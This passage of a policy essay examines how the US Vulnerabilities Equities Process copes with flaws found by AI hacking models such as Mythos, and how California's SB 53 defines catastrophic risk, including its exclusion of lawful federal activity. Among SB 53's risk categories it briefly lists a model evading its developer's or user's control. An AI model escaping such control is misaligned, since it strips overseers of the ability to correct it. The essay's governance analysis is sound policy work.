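Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials judge each software flaw individually, rather than the holder or the technology in general. When an agency finds a zero-day, officials from several departments decide whether to report it. They consider how many people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and how valuable it is for intelligence. The government published the current charter in November 2017, after the Shadow Brokers leak led to demands for more openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

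This process suits the output of a hacking model better than any rule based on who holds the model, because the right answer can differ from one flaw to the next. A flaw in a Russian missile controller and a flaw in Microsoft Windows carry very different risks for Americans, even if the same agency finds both with the same model. The process also accounts for leaks and rediscovery, at least in principle, because reviewers consider who else might find the flaw.

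The review board's biggest problem may be the volume of flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that AI systems found flaws in single or double digits through most of 2025, while Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands of serious ones. By July 2026, Project Glasswing had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure. These were not the NSA's findings. But if an agency found that many in a year, the board, which normally meets once a month, would have more than 500 to consider at each meeting.

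The board could cope by making rules for whole classes of flaw, such as automatically reporting everything in common browsers and debating only the rest. That would move the bottleneck to the people who receive the reports. Participants at a July conference said their workloads had risen sharply and were hard to sustain, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). The White House has tried to help with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to find flaws and distribute fixes faster. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that it launched on 14 July.

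AI should also lead the board to report more flaws. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as the United States and China develop AI that finds flaws. A flaw that seemed safe to keep secret for five years in 2012 might not be safe to keep for five months now.

Even if the equities process reviewed every flaw perfectly, it would not examine the model itself or decide who gets it. Anthropic decided who got the model when it chose the members of Project Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* discusses the project as an attempt to build a private version of the equities process. The comparison is helpful but generous, since the government's board includes departments with opposing interests, and Anthropic at first chose alone.

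#### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Californian law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, is the only one of the four rules written for AI. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

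- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to certain serious crimes, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

California's law excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer's published framework doesn't have to cover that risk, however large it is.

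The exclusion matters less for hacking than for weapons work. The definition covers a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully oversees it, so an operation that officers closely supervised would usually fall outside it even without the exclusion. But expert-level help with weapons counts however well it is supervised. Without the exclusion, a developer whose model helped design American nuclear weapons might have to assess that work as a catastrophic risk.

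The exclusion covers only lawful federal activity. If a British agency used a model exactly as the NSA did, the risk could still count in California. A state has little power to regulate the federal government, so the distinction makes sense constitutionally, but not as a measure of danger. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the exclusion among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, along with a higher revenue threshold and the removal of independent audits. The exclusion therefore looks more like a political compromise than a finding that government use is safe.

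Some of the law still applies to leaks and errors. Developers must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control if it leads to death or injury. Neither duty depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer that learned of a fatal leak from an agency would have to report it. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause might prevent the report.

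Leaving out government use is common elsewhere too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and acknowledges that military settings carry serious risks, but it doesn't examine those settings. That is a reasonable limit for a study, but a law that excludes military use leaves a gap unless some other body covers that use.

The Californian definition may spread, because the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for legislators, recommends that the federal government adopt a definition in line with SB 53's. If Congress copied the whole definition, the exclusion would become national policy. The framework would also partly address leaks by requiring anyone with privileged access to a model with reduced safeguards to protect it in proportion to the harm its theft could cause, with no exception for governments.
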